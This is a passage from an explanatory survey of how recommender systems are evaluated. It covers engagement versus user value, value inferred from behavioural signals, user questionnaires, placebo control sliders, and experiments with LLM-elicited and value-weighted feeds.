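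Defenders of engagement can answer many complaints by arguing that it is a sound measure but that companies track it over too short a period. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and passed that of a comparison group. Facebook found the reverse pattern when it removed some quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. Those users saw about 0.4% more posts after a month, but were less active than other users after two years.

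### The crisps and the salad

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that even a platform that cared only about its users' happiness could misread what they want from their behaviour. In their example, a party guest sits by a bowl of crisps and soon eats nearly all of them. A considerate host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

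Their model splits the user into two selves. The impulsive self, "system 1", reacts only to the item on the screen. If the item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self, "system 2", decides whether to stay, and it takes into account the time that the impulsive self is likely to waste later. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all. Four quantities determine what happens:

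- p, or moreishness, is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self.
- q, or span, is the chance after each item that the reflective self still wants more.
- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the person could have done in the time one item takes.

A session has two phases. At first the reflective self is getting something out of the feed. This lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, each with a net value of v − W. Then the reflective self has had enough, but the impulsive self may carry on, for p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W. Adding the phases together gives:

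expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, the person stays away and both figures are zero. The table shows the results for six invented feeds with W set to 1.

| Feed | p | q | v | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 4/5 | 1.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Holds interest longer | 0 | 5/6 | 1.5 | 6 | 3.0 |
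| More tempting | 1/2 | 4/5 | 1.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| More tempting and more valuable | 1/2 | 4/5 | 1.9 | 6 | 3.5 |
| Padded out | 0 | 9/10 | 1.2 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Far too tempting | 3/4 | 4/5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

Three of these feeds produce sessions of six items, yet the net benefit ranges from 1.5 to 3.5. A company that sees only session length can't tell them apart. Suppose it starts from the top row and increases only the feed's moreishness. Sessions lengthen until p reaches 5/7, about 0.71, where they average 7.5 items and the user's net benefit has fallen to zero. Past that point the user quits "cold turkey". Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in general, when only moreishness changes, the feed with the longest sessions leaves the user no better off than staying away.

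Tempting material can also be material people value, as the fourth row shows. A feed can also serve people badly without tempting them. The padded feed has no moreishness, but it doubles the length of the session and lowers the benefit, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) likewise treats engagement and benefit as separate quantities for a user who has no impulsive self and always picks the best item on offer.

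In the model, maximising session length does users little harm if no item is very moreish and all items have about the same value. For example, if p never exceeds 0.1, the average value of an item stays within 0.05 of 1.5, and sessions on the best possible feed last five items, the theorem limits the user's loss to about 0.67, against a benefit of roughly 2.5.

The model rests on three simplifying assumptions: items come independently from the same pool, so the tenth is as good a prospect as the first; users don't form habits; and users can accurately estimate what a visit will be worth to them. The argument about patience depends on the last assumption. Someone who faced the far-too-tempting feed but believed that p was only 1/2 would expect a benefit of 1.5, keep opening the app, and lose 0.5 each time. The company might then never see the eventual fall in use that is supposed to warn it.

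Kleinberg and colleagues openly assume that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones. This is a moral judgement that no data could confirm. A person who meant to read about monetary policy but watched funny dog videos instead may have had a better evening as a result. The reflective self is presumably also the one that fills in questionnaires, and defenders of engagement complain that those answers are idealised.

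The theorems establish the conditions under which session length can mislead, but not how often it does, because that depends on the values of p, q and v for real content, which platforms don't observe. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a company could get some idea by asking people how satisfied they were after long and short sessions, inserting a break to see whether they leave, or checking whether longer sessions come with fewer people visiting. The answer probably varies by subject. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe reported that engagement and quality diverged more for political and health content, and in 2021 Facebook stopped ranking political posts higher for predicted comments or shares.

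*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) uses a related model to study whether users can correct the feed themselves by being choosy about what they engage with. Suppose you want calm music while you work, but you also love a singer whose songs distract you. If the singer holds your attention for ten minutes at a time and calm music for four, a system that maximises listening time will keep suggesting the singer unless you turn those songs down more than 60% of the time. Each time you do, you give up something you'd have enjoyed, so the effort is worthwhile only if you look far enough ahead. Shirali finds that a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click on a button that does nothing else, can greatly reduce how far ahead users need to look. This is a theoretical argument for "Not interested" buttons, provided that the system acts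 on them.

### Inferring value from several signals

If no single behaviour reliably measures what people want, several together might do so better. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, treat the value of a recommendation as psychologists treat intelligence or depression, as something that can't be observed directly but can be inferred from its effects. They estimate the probability that the user valued an item, given everything the user did with it, rather than choosing weights for likes, replies and clicks by hand.

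To do this they needed an anchor, meaning one signal whose relation to value they were willing to assume. For Twitter's notifications, they chose the "See less often" button, assuming that nobody presses it on something they value. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2% of people who open a notification they don't value press the button, while only 0.5% of people who open and then retweet press it. Since every press comes from someone who didn't value the notification, about a quarter of the retweeters (0.5 ÷ 2) didn't value it, and the probability that a retweeter did is about 75%.

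They fitted the model to three days of data covering millions of users, starting from a probability of 0.5 that a notification had value. A click raised the probability to 0.65, watching a video to 0.77 and replying to 0.93. Unlike the usual weighted sum, the model could also let the weight of one signal depend on another. Spending a long time in the app afterwards was strong evidence of value if the notification had brought the person there (0.91), but weak evidence if they were already in the app (0.64).

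The results depend heavily on the designers' assumptions about how behaviours are related. An earlier version of Milli and colleagues' model did not account for people often opening a notification to see what it is before pressing "See less often". As a result, most behaviours appeared to be evidence against value, and the figure for a click was 0.32. They corrected the model because the results looked wrong, which was reasonable, but their expectations therefore helped shape the measure.

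Using "See less often" as the anchor also has limits, because the model then measures something closer to the absence of a complaint than to value. Milli and colleagues note that people may reply because they are angry, yet in their model a reply is strong evidence of value. If angry repliers rarely press "See less often", the model cannot detect that they would rather not have seen the post.

Milli and colleagues don't report their measure's effect on engagement, because a measure meant to differ from engagement can't be judged by it. They propose checking it with five kinds of evidence used in educational and psychological testing. First, the recorded behaviours should be rich enough to reflect what people value. Second, people should act for the reasons the designers suppose. A "favourite" fails this requirement, since people also use it to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation. Third,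 the signals should relate to each other as expected. Fourth, the measure should agree with outside evidence such as surveys. Fifth, using it should have good consequences. Milli and colleagues test only the relations between signals, so they have not yet shown that their method succeeds in measuring value.

Other approaches combine behaviour with what people say when asked. Anwar (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, proposes using explicit feedback alongside people's choices to separate lasting enrichment from momentary appeal. Five of the seven platforms at the 2024 workshop already used surveys about individual posts, typically to train a model that predicts how other users would answer. One platform put the correlation between predicted and actual answers at about 0.2, which is weak. Later sections cover experiments that compare stated and revealed preferences directly.

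### Whose interests count

Even a perfect measure of what each user values would not settle whose values the ranking should serve. Stray and colleagues count users, creators, platforms and people who don't use the service as stakeholders. Their interests conflict in different ways. A service can often improve one user's recommendations without making another's worse, but creators compete for the same places on the screen. A song only slightly less suitable than the one above it can get far less attention. Spotify deliberately gives some exposure to less popular artists.

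Economists analyse such conflicts using a formal framework called social choice, which scores each possible outcome for each person and combines the scores. Suppose one ranking gives 1,000 listeners a benefit of 1 each and a new musician nothing, while another gives the listeners 0.99 each and the musician 5. The totals are 1,000 and 995, so the first ranking is chosen. If the musician's livelihood counts three times as much as a listener's pleasure, the second total becomes 1,005 and the second ranking is chosen. The arithmetic doesn't determine what the weight should be. Stray and colleagues conclude that no method of adding up preferences is free of value judgements, because someone has to decide what people are choosing between and whose preferences count.

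Some critics think it is a mistake to start from the individual user. Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025) express this view in the title of their paper on evaluation, *De-centering the (Traditional) User*. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that accurate predictions about individuals can together produce bad results for everyone. Quick emotional reactions are the easiest to predict, feedback loops reinforce them, and across millions of people this may lead to intergroup hostility that no one wanted.

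Lerman's clearest evidence is MusicLab, an experiment in which people rated songs by unknown artists, listed by number of previous downloads. Small early leads grew, so the same song could be a hit in one group and a flop in another identical group, and its quality was a poor predictor of which. MusicLab had no personalisation, and each listener could reasonably have started with the most popular songs, so the distortion arose because earlier choices influenced later ones.

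The theory is much less secure when extended to polarisation and mental health, and Lerman acknowledges that the causal effect on mental health is still disputed. Stray and colleagues point out that polarisation in the United States began rising decades before social media, and that it has not risen in several other countries with similar internet use. Americans whom researchers paid to leave social media for several weeks became slightly less polarised over political issues, but a similar study in Bosnia and Herzegovina found that ethnic polarisation increased. Like the two-selves model, the theory explains how harm could arise, but the size of that harm still has to be measured.

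Economists have described another collective problem, which would persist even if everyone were perfectly reflective. Suppose that being the only one in the class without an app makes a student 15 units worse off than if the app didn't exist, and that joining recovers 10 of them. Joining is the sensible choice, but it still leaves the student 5 units worse off than if there were no app. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, found this pattern in experiments that gave college students real incentives. TikTok and Instagram appeared beneficial by the standard economic measure but harmful once the researchers counted the effects on non-users. The result concerns whole platforms, so it doesn't show that a different ranking would help. But it does mean that the loss wouldn't show up in what students do or in what they say they want from their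 own feeds, and that no personal setting could undo it.

One response is to rank for society's interests directly. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023) proposes having a language model rate how posts bear on democratic attitudes and using those ratings in the ranking. It answers the charge of social engineering by arguing that every feed already takes a position on such values, if only by accident. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks engagement is neutral, but it doesn't settle who should choose the values. China's rules on "mainstream value orientations" are also an attempt to rank for society's interests, as the state defines them. Stray and colleagues say the field still lacks an agreed process for making such choices with all the affected groups.

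## What users report: questionnaires and interviews

Clicks and watch time may not reliably show what people value, so researchers can ask them instead. Most do this with questionnaires about perceived qualities, meaning how accurate, varied, clear or controllable a recommender system seems to its users. Perceived control, for example, is how much control users feel they have, which may differ from how much they actually have.

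### ResQue

A single question such as "do you feel in control?" is easy to misread, so researchers usually write several statements about the same quality and combine the answers. They call the quality a construct because nobody can observe it directly. The best-known set of constructs for recommender systems is ResQue. *A User-Centric Evaluation Framework of Recommender Systems* (Pu and Chen, 2010) began with 60 questions. A year later, in *A User-Centric Evaluation Framework for Recommender Systems*, Pu, Chen and Hu cut these to 32 by their count, covering 15 constructs. People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

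The constructs form four layers. Perceived qualities include the accuracy, novelty and diversity of the suggestions. Beliefs include usefulness, ease of use, control and transparency. Attitudes are satisfaction and trust, and intentions are plans to use the system again or buy what it suggests.

Three statements cover control: "I feel in control of modifying my taste profile", "The recommender allows me to modify my taste profile", and one about how easy this was. Only one covers transparency, "I understood why the items were recommended to me." A user who has found a settings page could honestly agree with all three control statements without knowing whether the settings change anything, and a user who has read a plausible but false explanation could honestly agree with the transparency statement.

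To test the questionnaire, Pu and colleagues recruited 239 people in Europe and Asia through mailing lists in the summer of 2010. About three quarters were in their twenties. Each person chose a site they knew, most often Amazon, wrote down something it had recommended, and then answered the questions. The researchers kept questions whose answers were correlated. The three statements meant to measure control had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86, where values closer to 1 indicate more consistent answers across the statements. This is good evidence that the statements measure the same thing, but alpha can't show whether that thing is control.

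The same procedure removed questions about whether suggestions suited the occasion, because the answers correlated poorly with the rest. This made the questionnaire more consistent, but whether a film suits the occasion may matter a lot to the person choosing it.

### From perception to satisfaction

Pu and colleagues then used a structural equation model to link the constructs. In such a model, the researcher draws arrows from supposed causes to supposed effects, for example from control to satisfaction. A program estimates the strengths of all the arrows together and checks whether they reproduce the correlations in the answers. A strength of 0.5 means that when the cause is one standard deviation higher, the effect tends to be half a standard deviation higher, with the other causes held constant. Multiplying the strengths along each route from one construct to another, then adding the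 results, gives the total effect.

In ResQue, feeling in control was associated with satisfaction nearly as strongly as perceived accuracy was. Control has a direct path to satisfaction of 0.14 and an indirect path through usefulness of 0.19 × 0.50, for a total of about 0.24. Perceived accuracy is linked to satisfaction only through usefulness, with a total of 0.57 × 0.50, or about 0.29.

The link between control and the intention to use the site again is much weaker. It is about 0.09 when every route from control to intention is counted, and the plain correlation was only 0.04. People's plans to return to a site apparently depended little on whether they felt in control of it. A company that judged its recommender by loyalty would therefore have had little reason to add controls.

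Pu and colleagues call these relationships causal, which overstates the evidence. All the answers came from the same people in one sitting, and someone who likes Amazon may give it high marks for everything. A model with some of the causal directions reversed might fit the data about as well. The intentions are also only what people said they would do.

A 2012 framework by Bart Knijnenburg and co-authors addresses part of this problem. It begins with objective aspects of the system that an experimenter can change, such as its algorithm or a slider. These shape how people perceive the system, which shapes their experience, such as satisfaction with a chosen film. The last step is interaction, or what people then do. Personal and situational characteristics, such as expertise or concern about privacy, can also affect the result.

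Suppose a film site gives a randomly chosen half of its visitors a slider for older or newer films. In this invented example, the slider raises users' sense of control by 0.5 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of control is associated with 0.4 standard deviations more satisfaction. Sense of control then accounts for a satisfaction gain of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. If the slider group is 0.30 more satisfied overall, the other 0.10 has another cause, perhaps better films. The 0.5 is a causal effect because the site assigned the slider at random. The 0.4 is less certain to be causal, since a person in a good mood may report both more control and more satisfaction.

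Pu and colleagues objected that the framework's evidence came from six separate studies of multimedia recommenders, and that nobody had validated its constructs together. The objection is fair, though they had a rival questionnaire of their own. The framework's main advantage is that it records what the system does separately from what users think it does, so researchers can notice when the two differ.

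### Four accurate models and 445 film fans

Knijnenburg and Joseph Konstan were among the researchers who later applied these ideas to deep learning. *What Are We Optimizing For?* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2024) compared two older methods with four deep-learning models that had high accuracy scores on a standard set of film ratings. One of the older methods, SVD, summarises users and films as short lists of numbers, and the other recommends what similar users liked.

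In spring 2023, researchers emailed active users of the film site MovieLens, and 445 replied, about 14% of those the emails reached. Each person saw four lists of 12 films, three from deep-learning models and one from an older method, and rated each list from 1 to 5 on seven qualities. The table gives the average scores.

| Model | Novelty | Serendipity | Diversity | Transparency | Trust | Accuracy | Satisfaction |
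|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD (older) | 2.76 | 2.61 | 3.96 | 3.59 | 3.50 | 3.28 | 3.50 |
| Similar users (older) | 2.83 | 2.57 | 4.00 | 3.25 | 3.23 | 3.01 | 3.16 |
| NCF | 3.10 | 2.50 | 3.66 | 3.52 | 3.47 | 3.21 | 3.46 |
| GLocal-K | 3.61 | 2.36 | 3.43 | 3.20 | 3.14 | 2.88 | 3.14 |
| BERT4Rec | 2.97 | 2.67 | 3.66 | 2.93 | 3.10 | 2.81 | 3.12 |
| SSE-PT | 2.54 | 3.25 | 3.97 | 2.40 | 2.88 | 2.82 | 3.13 |

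GLocal-K recommended the most novel films and SSE-PT the most surprising ones, but every deep-learning model except NCF scored clearly lower than SVD on transparency, trust, perceived accuracy and satisfaction. Users perceived models with excellent benchmark scores as less accurate than SVD, a much simpler method. This conflicts with Pu and colleagues' argument, based on their earlier studies, that perceived and measured accuracy go together.

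The result is weaker evidence against deep learning than it first appears. The other older method also trailed SVD, and its satisfaction score was almost the same as those of the three weaker deep-learning models. Sun and colleagues used the settings from the models' original papers instead of tuning them to the new data, which may have hurt the models' performance. They also measured each quality with a single question. The four models date from 2017 to 2021, so the scores don't describe current feeds.

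A model that engineers can interpret does not make its suggestions clear to users who never see the interpretation. The original papers on BERT4Rec and SSE-PT presented these models as interpretable because an engineer can inspect which past films influenced a suggestion, but users gave them the lowest marks for transparency. The lists showed only titles, years and links, so users had to guess why a film was there, and they apparently found this harder when the films were surprising.

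Of the 294 people who added comments, 52 wanted only accuracy, 54 wanted accuracy balanced with novelty, and 27 asked for transparency. One said they trusted MovieLens "because I can't tell where the recommendation came from" and found traceable suggestions mechanical. An average score for transparency hides people like this, who prefer not to know where recommendations come from.

### Recommenders that talk

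ResQue has statements about labels and page layout, which make little sense for a chatbot. *CRS-Que* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) extends it to conversational recommender systems, on the grounds that criteria for graphical interfaces may be inadequate for conversation. The additions cover the quality of the dialogue.

Mehta (2026), in *HELM*, goes further, with a scheme for recommenders built on large language models. It has five dimensions:

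- Intent alignment is how well the system meets stated and unstated goals.
- Explanation quality includes whether an explanation is informative, personal and faithful.
- Interaction naturalness covers fluency and coherence.
- Trust and transparency includes whether the system admits uncertainty.
- Fairness and diversity covers users, suppliers and the range of items.

Mehta recruited 12 experts in film, books and food, rather than users, to judge 847 scenarios with scripted user profiles. The reported agreement between the experts was good, but each rated only 70 to 80 scenarios. That gives at most 960 ratings for 847 scenarios, so most scenarios can have had only one rater.

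GPT-4 scored highest of the five systems on four dimensions, including 4.35 out of 5 for naturalness. It came last on fairness and diversity with 3.12, behind a recommender that picked items at random, because it kept suggesting famous titles. An older type of recommender with fixed explanation templates was slightly better than GPT-4 at predicting what people would choose, but its overall score was much lower (3.08 against 3.91). GPT-4 is several generations old, so Mehta's method now matters more than the ranking.

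One comparison in the study suggests that ratings can be misleading. The experts rated GPT-4's explanations 4.02 for faithfulness and the templates 3.78, presumably because GPT-4's were better written. But an automated check against facts about the items found errors in 18.3% of GPT-4's explanations, while the templates were 97.1% accurate. The check could confirm that a film was a slow family drama, but not that the system chose it for that reason.

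HELM has no dimension for user control. Its intent alignment dimension covers whether the system follows a request during a conversation, but HELM does not test whether the system still follows that request a week later.

### What people do to steer their feeds

Questionnaires can only cover behaviour their designers have thought of. For *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 people in Mandarin, mostly young users of Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok) and Xiaohongshu (a sharing app also known as RedNote). They asked how people try to influence what they see and sorted the answers into 28 behaviours.

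Six behaviours were explicit feedback, such as blocking an account or choosing topics. The most common by far was pressing "Not interested", which 21 people mentioned. Thirteen were unintentional implicit feedback, such as commenting, sharing or buying something without thinking about the algorithm.

The other nine were what Li and colleagues call intentional implicit feedback, ordinary actions that people take in the hope that the system will infer something from them. Twenty people deliberately ignored or swiped past posts, 19 ran searches to attract new material, and 12 left the app for a while, in one case to let the system "cool down". One talked loudly about a subject near the phone, believing the app was listening.

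People chose the type of feedback to suit their aim. Li and colleagues found that users gave explicit feedback in 10 of 12 cases where they wanted to get rid of offensive or low-quality posts, and intentional implicit feedback in 24 of 29 cases where they wanted a more varied feed. Some avoided "Not interested" because it seemed too strong. One woman swiped past instead, because she feared that if many people pressed "Not interested", a post might not reach those who needed it.

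This complicates the usual distinction between explicit and implicit signals. A user may swipe quickly as a deliberate signal to the app or just out of impatience, and the log records both the same way. A search may reflect a one-time need. One participant had often searched for an anime series called *Haikyuu!!*. She then moved on to another series and searched for that, but the app kept filling her feed with *Haikyuu!!*.

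The interviews are good evidence of what people try and why, but not of what works. Several participants said that "Not interested" had little or slow effect, and YouTube users made the same complaint in a Mozilla survey. One participant thought the platform was testing her by cutting the topic slightly to see whether she noticed, so she had to keep pressing the button. She may have been right, but people would also invent such a theory if the button did nothing. With 34 participants, mostly aged 18 to 25, the counts are also weak evidence of how common each habit is.

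### The slider that did nothing

In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Kristen Vaccaro and co-authors tested how people respond to a control that doesn't work. They combined interviews with an online experiment in which people browsed a Twitter feed. Some had a slider for choosing more or less popular posts, and others had an identical slider that only shuffled the feed. People were more satisfied when they had a slider, whether it worked or not, and the fake one raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. When the feed didn't match their expectations, they often held themselves responsible.

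The fake slider acted as a placebo. If the finding holds generally, a company could raise its scores for control and satisfaction by adding buttons that do nothing.

A larger study co-authored by Vaccaro found a much smaller effect. *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 762 American adults who browsed a Twitter feed for 60 seconds with a working slider, a fake one, another button or no control. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale. Further experiments with 123 Twitter users also found only small differences.

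Hsu and colleagues suggest a reason for the discrepancy. In 2018, people saw only ten posts at a time, and moving the slider brought up others, even when the slider was fake. Part of the gain may have come from having more to read. In the newer experiment, everyone could keep scrolling through the feed, so the slider had less to add.

They also tested other explanations. A button that only swapped the top two posts did not noticeably raise satisfaction, so clicking alone probably doesn't please people. Shuffling the feed without a slider didn't help either. The small gain appeared among people who used a slider, which fits the idea that they were more satisfied because they expected it to improve the feed. But only about 30% of those who had a slider used it, and people who choose to use a control may differ from those who don't. Evidence from outside recommender systems also suggests that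 illusions of control are rarer than psychologists once thought. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments in which choosing rarely made people feel more likely to get a good result unless it actually improved their chances.

Even with the smaller placebo effect, perceived control is not a reliable measure of actual control. The fake slider raised the estimated chance of a high score for feeling in control from 8% to 12%, and the estimate for the working slider was, if anything, slightly lower. The scores could not be used to distinguish a working control from a broken one, even though every post displayed its number of likes. People might notice the fault after a month rather than a minute of use, but the buttons on real platforms are usually harder to check than this slider because their effects are delayed and vaguely described.

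The experiment also revealed a problem with the questions about control. Hsu and colleagues used two statements, "I felt in control" and a reversed one about forces the person couldn't control, but answers to the two correlated at only 0.36. Among the Twitter users, people who had a slider and ignored it reported more control but no more satisfaction. They may have meant that they could have changed the feed, whereas people who used the slider may have meant that they did change it.

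### What the answers are good for

An evaluation based on how much control users feel they have needs a comparison with a button that does nothing. In an invented example, users rate their sense of control at 3.0 on average without a button, 3.5 with a disconnected button and 3.6 with a working one. A company that compared only the working button with no button would report a gain of 0.6, although the disconnected button produces 0.5 of it. Deceiving users with a disconnected button raises ethical problems outside an experiment they have consented to. Evaluators can avoid the deception by comparing the feeds of accounts that use the button with those of accounts that don't.

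Low questionnaire scores are more informative than high ones. If people say they couldn't find a setting or didn't understand an explanation, the design has failed them, even if the code works correctly. But people may say they felt in control even when the setting doesn't work.

Questionnaires remain the natural way to learn what users know best, such as whether they enjoyed a film, felt overwhelmed, or wanted fewer surprises. They can also show that users dislike an effective design. In *Am I in Control?*, Monge Roffarello and De Luca (2026) tested several changes to the TikTok feed meant to strengthen people's sense of agency. Participants liked paginated scrolling best, although its measured effects were subtler. Designers need to know both what users like and what works, because people may switch off an effective intervention that annoys them.

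Asking users how a setting works can reveal more than asking how it feels. Hsu and colleagues recommend asking people why they use a feature and what they think it does, then comparing their answers with what it actually does. They cite Facebook users who wrongly believed that turning off ads based on partners' data would stop the company from tracking them. The same method would show whether people who press "show less" expect fewer such items or none, which a satisfaction score could easily miss.

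## Experiments with new controls and explanations

Researchers can isolate the effect of a single control by building a prototype, giving people different versions and comparing the results. Prototypes can also include controls that no large platform offers. The conclusions such an experiment can support depend on what the researchers measure, which may be people's feeling of control, their preference between two feeds or just their ability to tell the feeds apart.

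### A notice people can read but not refuse

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negotiating the Shared Agency between Humans & AI in the Recommender System*, designed a mock news site to test whether transparency and control give people a sense of agency, meaning the feeling that they can influence the system. The design has five versions:

- The site shows the headlines straight away.
- A notice first tells visitors what data the site collects to personalise the news, but they can't refuse.
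- The notice lets visitors accept or decline the data collection.
- Visitors can't refuse the data collection, but they can choose what proportion of the news an algorithm picks for them.
- Visitors can decline the data collection and also choose the proportion.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) published an experiment with 161 participants under the same title. A notice alone did not raise participants' sense of agency, and it could leave them feeling less empowered than seeing the headlines with no explanation. One plausible reason is that the notice reminds people of something they can't stop. Adding control, especially over the outcome, raised their sense of agency.

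The notice offered little transparency, because it listed types of data without explaining why any headline appeared. The result is therefore weak evidence about "why am I seeing this?" explanations. In the 2024 design, the control also only appeared to work, because every visitor sees the same 12 headlines. ChatGPT wrote them, and in a pre-test they were about equally interesting to Democrats and Republicans. Any difference in the answers must therefore come from the steps before the headlines, but the experiment measured how control feels when it changes nothing, much like the placebo sliders. The original plan was for 500 participants, and the 161 who took part would give only about 32 per version if they were spread evenly over the five versions.

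The same team then tied explanations more closely to controls in *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They built a mock TikTok with sliders that set how much each of five kinds of data should count, such as searches, viewing behaviour and friends' activity. A coloured icon on each video shows which kind contributed most. Someone who turns up the slider for viewing behaviour should then see more green icons, so the icons also let users check whether the slider is working. The 19 people who tried it said that such features helped them understand how their actions shaped the feed, while static explanations frustrated some of them. However, the team made the screens in a design tool to provoke discussion, with no recommender system behind them. A real service would have to work out how much each data source contributed to each recommendation,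 which is hard with a deep neural network.

The chatbot TKGPT changed real recommendations by reordering videos from TikTok's For You page when people typed requests. According to *Chat with the 'For You' Algorithm* (2025), people who felt more agency also understood the algorithm better. This could mean that steering a feed teaches people how it works, or that people who already understand it feel more able to steer it.

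### Sliders and interviews

Working sliders go back more than a decade. Harper, Xu, Kaur and colleagues (2015), in *Putting Users in Control of their Recommendations*, let people adjust how popular and how recent their recommendations were. In a simple version of the idea, the slider sets a bonus or penalty for popularity:

score = predicted rating + slider × popularity

Suppose the system predicts 4.2 stars for an obscure film with a popularity of 0.1, and 4.0 stars for a famous one with a popularity of 0.9. With the slider at zero, the obscure film ranks first. At 0.5, the famous film ranks first, with a score of 4.45 against 4.25. At −0.5, the obscure film ranks first, with a score of 4.15 against 3.55.

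Harper and colleagues found that people who had the controls rated the resulting recommendations much more highly, and that their preferred settings differed. The differences in settings are the better argument for user control, because they mean that no single default will suit everyone. The higher ratings are weaker support, since people may rate a list more highly simply because they helped to make it.

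A slider covers only the qualities its designers thought of. Written requests remove that limit, and Facebook's newest controls also accept them, but people then have to know what to ask for. Someone might request "funny posts" without considering whether political satire counts. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, call this problem the articulation gap, and they tried to close it by having a large language model interview people about the feed they want.

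In an interview with the model, the person describes what the feed is for, then which topics belong in it, then what the posts should be like, for instance in tone. After each answer, the person marks the preference as mild, ordinary or essential. One participant, who had asked for news about "my community", explained in the interview that this meant northeast Ohio. A sports fan's first description had produced a feed mostly about soccer. When asked which leagues mattered, the fan named the main American football, basketball and baseball leagues and a martial arts promotion.

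The model turns the answers into a detailed written specification. The system then discards posts that are irrelevant or that the person wants to exclude, and scores the rest. When the researchers tried to filter and score posts in one step, posts on excluded topics got high scores for their other merits. They fixed this by applying the exclusion before scoring, as with a weighted sum.

To test the interview, Popowski and colleagues recruited 400 American crowdworkers, who each wrote a description of a feed they would like. Half then did the interview. The other half wrote a second description, following instructions to consider the feed's purpose, its topics, how they wanted to feel and what to avoid. The system built a feed from each description using up to 20,000 Bluesky posts. Participants rated the top 20 posts in each of their two feeds and said which they preferred.

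| How people made the second feed | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the feed from their first description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Structured instructions | 33% | 37% | 28% |

The interview had a real but modest advantage. People liked 56% of the posts in the interview feeds, compared with 50% in the feeds from their first descriptions, and disliked 22%, compared with 28%. In a feed of 20 posts, that is about one more post liked and one fewer disliked. The structured instructions produced no reliable gain on either measure. Many people in that group barely changed what they had written, and several said they couldn't tell their two feeds apart.

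It is less clear that the interview questions caused the gain. The language model turned the interview answers into a scoring guide, with separate descriptions of ideal, acceptable and unwanted posts. The ranking model apparently received the structured instructions just as people had typed them. Some of the gain may therefore have come from better-organised input. A fairer comparison would have the language model rewrite both the answers and the instructions.

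The interview also changed how people judged posts. Those who took it rated the feeds from their first descriptions lower than the other group rated theirs. They may have worked out what they wanted and become more exacting. But answering a long series of questions about what a description left out could also make people think their first attempt was poor, which would make the second feed seem better by comparison.

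Specific requests can also backfire. Some people found the interview feed "extremely repetitive" and preferred the broader one. A Star Wars fan got fewer Star Wars posts after the interview because few posts met all of the fan's other requirements, so unrelated posts filled the rest of the feed. A larger pool of posts would help with this shortage, but not with the repetition.

The extra effort seems to have been tolerable, though participants were paid $11 for about 40 minutes. They reported about the same mental demand with the interview as with the structured instructions, and slightly less frustration (3.4 against 4.0 on a scale from 0 to 20), but some complained that the interviewer was slow. None of them compared the interview feed with their usual app's feed. The system could not offer pictures, videos or posts from people they knew, so a feed that was better than the one based on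 their own first description might still be much less appealing than Instagram's.

### Ranking by values

Another approach keeps the weighted sum but replaces predicted clicks and replies with human values. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, used 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. Schwartz arranges them in a circle, where neighbouring values tend to go together and opposite ones tend to conflict.

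GPT-4o, a language model, scores each post from 0 to 6 on every value. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the system multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. Suppose a user sets caring to 1 and achievement to −0.5. A nurse's appeal for a patient, with scores of 6 for caring and 2 for achievement, gets 6 − 1 = 5. A boastful post about a promotion, with 0 for caring and 5 for achievement, gets −2.5 and ranks lower.

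The system depends on the model recognising values in posts. On 4,562 posts that people had already labelled, the model's scores differed from the human consensus by 0.95 points on average, compared with 1.07 points for an individual person's scores. The model was about as reliable as a human rater, though neither was very precise.

In the first experiment, 141 American users of X filled in a 57-item questionnaire about their values. A browser extension collected posts from each person's For You feed, and a separate test site showed two unlabelled versions side by side, one in X's order and one ranked by a value the person held strongly. People correctly identified the feed that contained more of that value in 76% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They were right 90% of the time for caring but only 47% for "interpersonal conformity", which means avoiding upsetting other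 people.

The second experiment gave 250 people sliders for the values and limited how many each person could move. People later picked out their own feed in 72.6% of trials when they had changed one slider, and in 61.5% when they had changed more than one. If we assume that people either recognised their feed or guessed, they recognised it in about 45% of trials after changing one slider and 23% after changing more than one. A panel of 19 sliders lets people express more preferences, but it can make it harder for them to tell whether the feed reflects their choices.

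Both experiments tested whether people could recognise the value-ranked feed, but not whether they preferred it. Someone can correctly identify a feed as full of caring posts and still find it dull. The limit on recognition also matters for any test of transparency, because a system may faithfully follow complicated instructions without users being able to tell.

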